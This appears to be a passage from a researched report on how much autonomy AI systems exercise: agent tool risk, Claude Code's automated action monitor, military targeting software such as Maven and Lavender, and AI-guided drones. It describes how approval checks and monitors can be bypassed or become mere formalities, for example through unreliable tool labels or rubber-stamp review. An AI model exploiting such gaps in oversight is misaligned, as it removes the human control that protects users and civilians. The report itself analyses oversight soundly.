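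*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes by how well a user could recover from their effects. Tools that only read make up 62.1 percent. The other 38 percent change something, which is close to the 36 percent that the larger study labelled as action. The class that is hardest to recover from, which includes sending content to outsiders, makes up 21.5 percent of all the tools. About a fifth of the tools can therefore have effects that are hard to undo, even though under 1 percent of calls are irreversible, probably in large part because agents read and edit far more often than they send.

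Both figures are rough. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI assistance, and the labels describe what a tool is supposed to do. When Sufi reviewed a sample, he approved 148 ratings, most of them proposed by an AI. Of these, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The review is a reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it doesn't provide a better estimate, because Sufi is a co-author and the pair acknowledge some errors in the suggested ratings.

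By their account, a previous state can be restored exactly only if someone has recorded it in full, the user can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Software can often meet these conditions by saving a copy of a file before editing it. But a saved copy can't restore a flask that a robot arm has dropped, so the low rate of irreversible calls in mostly digital work shouldn't be assumed to apply to machines.

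Tool servers can also label their own tools as read-only or destructive, and agent software could use these labels to decide when to ask a person for approval. Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels to their five classes, and the result differed from their own draft classes for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. If software relied on the labels and asked for approval only above a certain class, 20 tools would have run without a prompt that the draft classes called for.

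How often people supervise an agent depends partly on its default settings. Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed its settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these prompts, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual actions.

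In August 2026 the company began replacing these prompts with an automated check as the default for its individual and team subscriptions. A second piece of software examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic published these figures to explain a change it wanted users to accept, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

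On the five-step scale, this moves Claude Code from action after approval to action under supervision, if the user is watching. The automated check is a safeguard, but it doesn't involve a person. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in this mode, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. The agents are then acting without supervision, which works well for code because it doesn't have to be used until someone has inspected it. This would be much riskier if the agents were moving equipment overnight.

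### Language models operating robots

Anthropic's data include one clear example of physical work, a group of calls for moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. The group was among those with the highest average risk, at 4.8 out of 10. It scored 2.9 for autonomy, which means the agents mostly seemed to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic sees the requests but not what happens afterwards, so the calls may have been simulated. It also excludes groups of calls from too few customers, so a handful of laboratories or drone operators could be using the model to control equipment without appearing in the results.

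In a setup like this, the language model would typically call a tool such as "move the arm to this position", and a conventional controller would drive the motors. Large models usually respond too slowly to correct a movement many times a second, so the controller makes those corrections, much as terminal guidance does in a drone.

Other robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements directly. *Physical AI* treats these models as a main line of research in robot manipulation. Such a robot doesn't need a tool server, so even a complete list of agent tools would not include it.

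The number of robots and drones that language models operate in regular service is therefore unknown, and demonstrations are a poor guide to it. *Physical AI* emphasizes reliability, real-time execution and long-term deployment, and separately discusses the step from successful attempts to sustained output. A robot that can load a machine once for a video may not be able to do it all day without help. A proper count would have to come from the robots' makers and operators, and include hours of work, how often a person stepped in, and whether the language model only chose the task or also steered the movement.

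## Targeting software that advises commanders

The Maven Smart System, a platform that the American armed forces use to choose targets, collects intelligence, proposes targets and suggests units to attack them. People decide whether to attack, and the system fires no weapons itself. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The government owns the platform and the company Palantir develops it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

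*Beyond Targeting*, a CSET brief (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), traces the spread of the Maven Smart System from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose first test of it in August 2020 did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, and by September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

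### From data to strike

Suppose a headquarters is looking for rocket launchers, and one is parked beside a farm. Finding and attacking it takes roughly seven steps.

1. Data comes in. Maven combines more than 150 inputs, including drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps. People decide which sources to connect, and the government is responsible for their quality.
2. In detection, image-recognition software marks an object that looks like a launcher. An imagery specialist checks whether it is one.
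3. In fusion, software links the image to other reports about the same place and puts them on a shared map. An analyst judges whether the reports really describe the same launcher.
4. In nomination, software ranks the launcher among other threats and puts it forward. Targeting staff check whether attacking it would serve the aims of the operation, and keep it on the list or drop it.
5. In pairing, software suggests the units best able to attack. A planner chooses the unit and the weapon.
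6. For approval, software presents the assembled information. Lawyers review the attack, and a commander authorises or refuses it.
7. For the strike, software can write the order in the right format and send it to the unit. A crew fires.

This simplified reconstruction combines the functions that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list for such systems with the description of American targeting in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Users can redesign the workflow, for example to run some steps in parallel, and parts of it are classified.

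Maven reaches the recommendation step of the five-step scale. It also sends the order, which goes slightly beyond advice, but only after a commander has decided. It would gain direct control if someone connected its output to a weapon's firing controls, so that no crew had to act. Some experimental programmes go part of the way. Their software is linked to the fire-control system and can cue a weapon automatically for its user, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

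Maven can also recommend a site that its image recognition never examined, such as a naval base that has been in an intelligence database for years. Such a recommendation is no more reliable than the database record.

### What the speed figures measure

In Maven's best-known result, a team of 20 in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from a 2024 study of the XVIII Airborne Corps by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat it in their brief.

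This is a hundredfold cut in staff, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Sensors, networks and weapons all improved in the 19 years between the two cases. The 2003 staff were also running an invasion, while the corps was demonstrating what its system could do. The comparison covers only staff numbers, so it doesn't show whether the team of 20 made more or fewer mistakes.

The result also applies only to artillery and missiles. Planning air strikes is much more complicated, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the lead time for a day's planned sorties at 72 hours. They propose AI tools to shorten that time, and others to keep artillery units supplied with ammunition, but say these tools do not exist yet.

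The US used Maven on a much larger scale in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Terrill, American officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. These rates don't show how long a person spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared some of the targets before the war.

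People involved in the Pentagon's internal review of one of the strikes said that in past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how the targets fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. These times cover only one part of the process and don't show how long lawyers and commanders then had to look at each target.

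It is also unclear what the officials meant by "identify". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The software may have found some of these in new intelligence, but it may mostly have sorted and ranked sites that planners already had on file, which would be a much smaller contribution.

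### Other uses, and the new agents

Most of Maven's 100,000 users probably don't choose targets, so counting every account as a case of AI targeting would overstate how much targeting there is. The Marine Corps, which had about 5,500 people using the system in one month this summer, has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Officials told Terrill that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations. It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

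On June 25, 2026, the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The department developed the agents with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the press release, quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

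This means the agents make recommendations, as Maven does. But whether the denial holds depends on what "select" means. If an agent scans thousands of reports and shows a commander three options, it has already left out all the others. The commander can reject all three but can't approve an option that the agent didn't show. Blanchard and Bruun make the same point about software that ranks targets, since the ranking affects which targets users look at.

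### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. In March, The Intercept (2026) had put the toll at 175 or more.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Just Security notes that the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, and that these were lawful targets. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes to the site as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued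 to list the school as a military facility.

The Pentagon's preliminary findings in March were that officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had created the target coordinates from this outdated record, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). The officers also relied on satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. Perhaps the military's images were somewhat older than reported, or nobody recognised the building as a school.

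Officials involved in the full investigation have since told Bloomberg, on condition of anonymity, that AI was one factor among several. They said the order for an overwhelming first attack had left too little time to finalise targets. They also cited gaps in the information about the site, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and over-reliance on AI. In particular, some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

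Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The software may have done everything the contract required while its users assumed it also performed a check that nobody had built. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

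A CNN report complicates this explanation. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The platform may have been separate from Maven, so the staff could have ignored its warnings while waiting for Maven's. But if CNN's sources are right, adding warnings to Maven will not solve the problem unless commanders also allow time to act on them.

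The staffing cuts removed another possible check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for limiting civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine. The Los Angeles Times leaves open whether one would have raised doubts about the target.

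Unnamed officials with knowledge of the investigation say over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The evidence so far doesn't show that AI found the school or mistook it for a base. The wrong label was in the database before the site went into Maven. Outdated records can lead to disaster without AI, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after planners relied on outdated maps.

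The Pentagon's report on the school strike might change this assessment, but the Pentagon had not released it by late October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers plan to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials have said for months that it is nearly complete. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress seek to force the report's release.

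### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's targeting software in Gaza raises the question of review time more directly. Blanchard and Bruun describe one system, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), as recommending targets from combined intelligence. A human operator formally authorises each strike, but the process is reportedly designed to minimise friction between recommendation and attack.

The most detailed account is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By this account, Gospel marks buildings and a second system, Lavender, marks people. Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", used phone location data to alert operators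 when a listed person was at a particular place, often the family home.

One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had reportedly approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 10 percent were wrong.

One person could review all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target is male would catch an error only if the software had marked a woman or a phone had passed to a woman. It would miss a wrongly marked policeman, a fighter's male relative or a man with the same name as a fighter.

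The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions in international law and the military's own orders.

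The military's description of its rules and the officers' description of their practice can both be accurate, since officers may not carry out the independent examination that the rules require. The military's denial that its software identifies militants is harder to reconcile with Abraham's article. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but none appear to be public. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent therefore depend on the accounts of anonymous officers who spoke to one journalist.

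### When advice amounts to control

Blanchard and Bruun compare advisory systems like these with autonomous weapons. They divide targeting into setting goals, building target lists, carrying out attacks and assessing the results. Their comparison comes down to these differences:

| | Autonomous weapon | Advisory system |
|---|---|---|
| Part of targeting | Carrying out attacks | Mainly target lists, attacks and assessment |
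| Role of the software | Applies a general decision that people made in advance | Informs a person's decision about a particular target |
| Effect of a false identification | The weapon attacks unless something stops it | Harm follows only if a person accepts it and acts |
| Main legal worry | The user's judgement may be out of date by the time of the attack | The user may rely on the software instead of judging |
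| Main safeguards | Limits on targets, area and time, and a way to intervene | Users who can challenge, correct or disregard the output |

Advisory systems and autonomous weapons can be hard to separate in practice. The American Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an advisory system can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon if speed and automation bias reduce the operator to passively approving whatever the software recommends. A later section examines experiments on automation bias.

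A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that control has passed from the reviewer to the software. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. One reviewer has fresh satellite images and catches 80 of the errors. Another sees only the software's own summary and catches five. The first approves 920 targets, including 20 wrong ones, and the second approves 995, including 95 wrong ones. Both approve more than 90% of the recommendations, despite the large difference in how many errors they catch. A better test is whether the reviewer would have stopped a wrong recommendation.

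To pass this test, the reviewer needs time and information from a source other than the one that produced the error. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender's reviewers had very little time. In Minab, more time might have changed little if staff had spent it looking at the same record and old images. A recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019 would have been more useful. A reviewer who lacks either one can still refuse a strike for other reasons, such as the number of bystanders, but is poorly placed to notice that the target itself is wrong.

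Even when individual reviews are brief, commanders still control how they use the software. They are therefore still to blame for the results, but this does not show that they choose the targets. By Abraham's account, officers chose to rely on Lavender's list despite knowing its error rate. This important decision was general, and the software applied it to particular people. Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar division of work in autonomous weapons.

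Whether advice from targeting software amounts to control depends more on the approval procedure than on the software. Two headquarters could run the same version of Maven, and approval could be a real decision in one and a formality in the other. Both would count as decision support. Distinguishing them would require knowing how long each review took, which sources the reviewer could consult and what share of wrong recommendations reviewers rejected. Neither the American nor the Israeli military appears to publish this information.

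Another reply is that approval keeps legal responsibility with a commander. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Blanchard and Bruun agree that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a machine. But a commander can be legally responsible for a strike without having the time or information to judge it.

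It does give commanders a reason to demand both, since the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A commander who approves a list without checking it may break the law, even if the software is usually right. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's report, which is not binding, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

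This incentive is weak if nobody enforces the rule, and enforcement is harder when many people contributed to the error. In Minab, those people included the analyst whose note went to the wrong system, the agency that supplied old data, the officers who created the coordinates, the officials who cut the review teams and the commander who approved the strike. Each could blame someone else, as well as the software. Almost seven months after the strike, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for it.

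## Weapons that choose or follow targets after launch

Maven leaves the firing to a crew, but the weapon they fire may have its own software. On many attack drones in Ukraine, a person picks the target and onboard software steers the drone into it, a method called terminal guidance. Fewer weapons can also search an area and pick the target themselves. Makers, officials and journalists call both kinds "AI drones", so a figure for AI drones doesn't show how many weapons choose their own targets.

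### How a drone takes over from its pilot

A first-person-view (FPV) drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. The pilot flies towards an area reported by reconnaissance, finds a truck in the video and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the truck by comparing each new camera image with earlier ones, and steers towards it. If the radio link fails after that, the drone can still finish the attack because the camera and software are on board.

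A drone's link to its pilot often fails near the end of the flight, where hills and buildings can block the signal and many vehicles carry jammers. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar, distinguishes portable jammers, which protect a few hundred metres around a valuable target, from larger equipment that disrupts signals over a much wider area. Terminal guidance mainly helps against portable jammers, because the drone can lock on to the target before it comes within their range. It doesn't help much if the link fails before the pilot has found a target.

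A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank, 20 kilometres away, without the drone's AI software (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

The basic technique is fairly simple, and Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares it to the focus tracking on a decent camera. A simple tracker follows a patch of the image and can lose a truck that drives into shadow. Newer software recognises the object as a truck, so it is more likely to keep tracking it.

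Recognition also makes it less clear who chose the target. Mex said that the developers trained the system on cars and motorcycles, and that if he places his mark two or three kilometres out, the system adjusts it to the car. If there is only one car on the road, this just makes his mark more precise, but if three cars are close together, the software might determine which one the drone hits.

### Weapons that search for a target

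People choose the area and the kinds of target before launching a weapon that searches for its own target. Its software then compares camera images with the target types it was trained to recognize. The weapon attacks when a match is close enough, so it can hit a vehicle that no operator has seen.

If terminal guidance loses a truck, the drone will probably miss or hit something nearby, whereas a searching weapon that misidentifies a vehicle can attack the wrong one anywhere in the area it searches. One of the experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

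Recognising a type of vehicle also doesn't establish who is inside. CSIS describes a Ukrainian add-on called ZIR whose software recognises tanks and artillery as well as civilian cars and minivans. An army may use such vehicles, so recognising a minivan isn't enough to determine whether it is a lawful target. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that nobody had worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

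The Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, is the strongest candidate for a widely used weapon that searches for its own targets. Ukraine uses it against Russian supply traffic. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards "a rough target area" and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). A weapon that works this way without anyone approving the target meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon system.

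However, a commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, says that drones of this class home in "semi-autonomously". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* says of the country's AI systems in general that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. These accounts are compatible if the Hornet can search by itself but a crew with a working video link approves each attack, or if "decision" means the decision to launch towards a particular road, in which case the software picks the truck. The ministry's statement doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

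### How many drones have these abilities

According to CSIS, the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year. These figures count purchases, so fewer AI-guided drones may have reached the front. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance. No published count appears to show whether Ukraine reached that goal.

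Deployment figures suggest that most of Ukraine's FPV drones probably had no AI guidance. More than 80,000 AI-enhanced systems had been sent to the war, according to Dir.bg's *Военните AI дронове на Ерик Шмид постигат 70% успеваемост в Украйна*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times investigation. Ukraine produced close to three million FPVs in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Even if all 80,000 systems had been fitted to FPVs made that year, less than 3 percent of those drones would have had one. The count may omit some makers, though, and the Kyiv Independent described AI on FPVs as "fairly standard issue", largely in the form of terminal guidance. Perhaps most units had access to guided drones but still flew mostly ordinary ones.

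*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, but gives no starting number. If the total number of successful strikes stayed the same, AI-guided strikes made up at most 10 percent of them in January, because ten times a larger share would exceed the total. A starting share of 1 percent would then mean about 10 percent now, and 5 percent would mean about half. If the total doubled, the limit on the starting share is 20 percent.

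The share is probably much higher among drones that fly beyond the front line. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The figure is for combat use, but it comes from one unnamed person. A Russian security source quoted in the same article said that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes and that people control some of the drones sent against valuable targets. The two sources may be describing different drones. A drone on a pre-programmed route flies itself, but it doesn't choose its target if people entered the target's location in advance.

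At that rate, Ukraine would use about 40,000 Hornets a year, equal to 1.3 percent of its FPV output in 2025. If few FPVs can search for their own targets, perhaps one or two percent of Ukraine's attack drones can do so. The share of attacks in which drones search for their own targets without approval is presumably smaller.

Russia has published even less. Its defence minister said in June that Russian drones use AI for image recognition, automatic target capture and navigation, according to *【露ドローン、AI導入で画像認識、自動捕捉＝ベロウソフ国防相】* (2026) from Sputnik 日本, the Japanese service of a Russian state outlet. He gave no numbers in that account. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, the Russia researcher Kateryna Stepanenko says that Russian operators still determine the target, but drones increasingly then pursue it on their own. Russia has also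 built large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't block the cable, so these drones have less need for terminal guidance.

The Ukrainian ministry wants AI and computer vision on every drone at the front. It says more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones and units use more than 70 systems. These figures don't show what share of drones use AI.

### Whether terminal guidance raises hit rates

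CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If every launch has the same chance of hitting, a unit needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent. This roughly matches CSIS's separate statement that one or two drones can replace eight or nine.

The paper also says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That holds only if the starting rate is near 20 percent, since a rise from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold improvement. Breaking Defense went further, describing a million guided drones as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power." If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit, the fleet's total hits rise only 2.5 times, so a twelvefold increase would also require almost five times as many drones.

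The starting rate is the weakest part of the estimate. CSIS itself puts the hit rate of highly skilled operators at 30–50 percent. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units were in that range, with new pilots as low as 10 percent, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer in a Ukrainian drone team, kept statistics on its flights in late 2024 and early 2025 and reported in War on the Rocks that 43 percent hit the intended target. A drone that hits 75 percent of the time is less than twice as accurate as his team was.

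The high success rates reported for guided drones come mostly from people who make or sponsor them. The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20 to 80 percent. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that the company's module also hit in all of its first ten test launches. That is impressive, but the sample is small. A system that hits 74 percent of the time would hit ten out of ten in about one such test in twenty. Dir.bg reports a direct-hit rate above 70 percent for the Bumblebee, a drone made by the same company as the Hornet.

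A Ukrainian unit commander called Michael said his tests of AI guidance were "quite inconclusive" and that the target had to stand out clearly from its background, according to Euromaidan Press's 2025 summary of a *Forbes* article. He thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80 percent. DW cites reports that many HX-2 drones from the German company Helsing were not fit to fly or crashed soon after take-off in 2025 tests, and that few hit their targets. Helsing rejected these reports and called its first results encouraging.

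| Account | Who or what steered the final approach | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, before guidance | Pilots | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| The Christian Science Monitor | Pilots in most units, 2024 | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| War on the Rocks | Pilots in one team | 43% | 2.3 |
| Euromaidan Press | A skilled pilot with good equipment | 80% | 1.3 |
| CSIS, with guidance | Software | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |
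| Dir.bg | Software on the Bumblebee | Over 70% | Under 1.4 |

The rates may not have the same denominator. Euromaidan Press says jamming reportedly brings down at least half of FPVs before they reach the target. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that is lost before it is locked on to a target, so a figure of 80 percent may count only the drones that got close enough to lock on. If 100 drones take off, 60 get a lock and 80 percent of those hit, the developer can truthfully report 80 percent, but the unit gets 48 hits from 100 drones, or about two drones per hit.

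A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. CSIS says guided drones strike within a "reasonable" radius, so they will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point. A good pilot can aim for the thin armour at the rear of the turret. Guidance could therefore reduce the number of drones needed per destroyed tank by less than it reduces the number needed per hit.

The Ukrainian ministry's trial, announced in September 2026, is the best recent test because all the makers faced the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven makers passed, which required at least two hits in up to three attempts. But a drone with a 50 percent hit rate would have an even chance of passing, and the published criteria did not include jamming or camouflage.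 The trial shows that several products can hit a moving vehicle, but it can't confirm a hit rate of 70–80 percent at the front.

Terminal guidance probably helps a lot when an average pilot attacks a clearly visible target protected by a jammer. The fivefold improvement looks more like the best case than the normal one, and skilled teams probably gain less than twofold. For a better estimate, units would need to fly guided and unguided drones against similar targets and count every launch.

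### Air and missile defence

The automatic modes of the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system follow fixed rules. A radar detects an object, and software calculates its speed and course. If the object meets criteria people set in advance, such as heading for the ship faster than a certain speed, the software aims and fires.

The American Aegis missile system has a similar mode. (A later section discusses the Patriot accidents of 2003.) Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks, fires at incoming rockets too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land, so its crew can ignore one heading for an empty field. The defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote in 2018 that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire under human supervision without approval for each shot.

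Simple criteria like these work better in air defence than on a road, because few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. They work less well near airports or friendly aircraft.

Ukraine's new interceptor drones rely more on learned software. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in October 2025, according to CSIS, so Ukraine needs cheap interceptors that don't each tie up a skilled pilot. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes one that shot down a Shahed with 95 percent of the process automated. The operator selects the target with a click, and the drone then flies to it, recognises it and steers into it. Because the automated 95 percent doesn't include choosing the target, this is action after approval on the five-step scale.

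An interceptor that picks its own targets may be close. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister says that a fully automated interceptor does not exist yet but that "we have partly implemented it in some devices". The founder of The Fourth Law claims there could be thousands of them by the end of 2026. Russia's defence minister has said that the results of work on AI for air defence will be in use by November.

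### Loitering munitions and uncrewed aircraft

A loitering munition is a drone that can circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into the target. The term covers drones that pick their own targets as well as drones whose operators pick them. The Harpy finds its own targets, while the crew of its successor, the Harop, can watch video and choose the target. On Russia's Lancet, an operator picks the target and can then let software lock on and control the dive. Early versions of the lock-on had problems, but by March 2025 crews used it in about a third of attacks, according to Euromaidan Press.

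Uncrewed combat aircraft usually carry missiles or bombs and return to base after a mission. The best-known ones, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, are remotely piloted. Software keeps them stable and can follow a planned route, but the remote crew finds the target and releases the weapon.

Software does more of the flying in newer jets. The US Air Force's YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which first flew in 2025, are meant to accompany crewed fighters. A pilot or controller gives them a task, and the software works out the turns and speeds. The Air Force says people will decide when these aircraft use weapons. In a December 2025 test, an Australian MQ-28 shot down a target drone with a missile after the crew of another aircraft authorised the attack.

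Software can also handle close combat manoeuvres. In 2023, machine-learning software flew an experimental American jet, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The X-62A had safety pilots on board, and the tests used no live weapons. The software had no authority to choose a target or shoot.

### Reported cases of fully autonomous attack

The best-known case is from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts described fighting around Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the UN-recognised government pursued troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that uncrewed combat aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

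There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not that it attacked anyone autonomously, although many news articles presented the episode as the first time a drone had attacked people on its own. The panel's "or" leaves open which weapon made the attacks, and "remotely" could mean that people were steering. The sentence about data links describes how the weapon was set up, and the panel did not identify a particular strike in which the software chose the target. The maker, STM, had advertised an autonomous mode, but its chief executive later said that the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

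In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had attacked targets on a small scale without human involvement. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Examining a captured drone can show what its equipment can do, but may not show whether an operator was still choosing the targets.

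Experts also disagree about whether anyone has fielded such weapons. CSIS's 2026 paper on defining autonomy says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but it later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Euromaidan Press concludes from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons don't exist yet, but quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says that both sides have the capability and rarely use it.

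Part of the disagreement is about definitions. CSIS describes a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The American definition requires much less, so the Harpy arguably meets it despite lacking most of those abilities.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular attack was autonomous, because an autonomous attack looks the same as a remotely piloted one. In December 2024, Ukrainian ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without any infantry. A Russian soldier there would have seen only machines, but according to CSIS, people were steering them from a distance. Video from a drone's camera doesn't show whether the drone was autonomous either, unless it includes the operator's commands.

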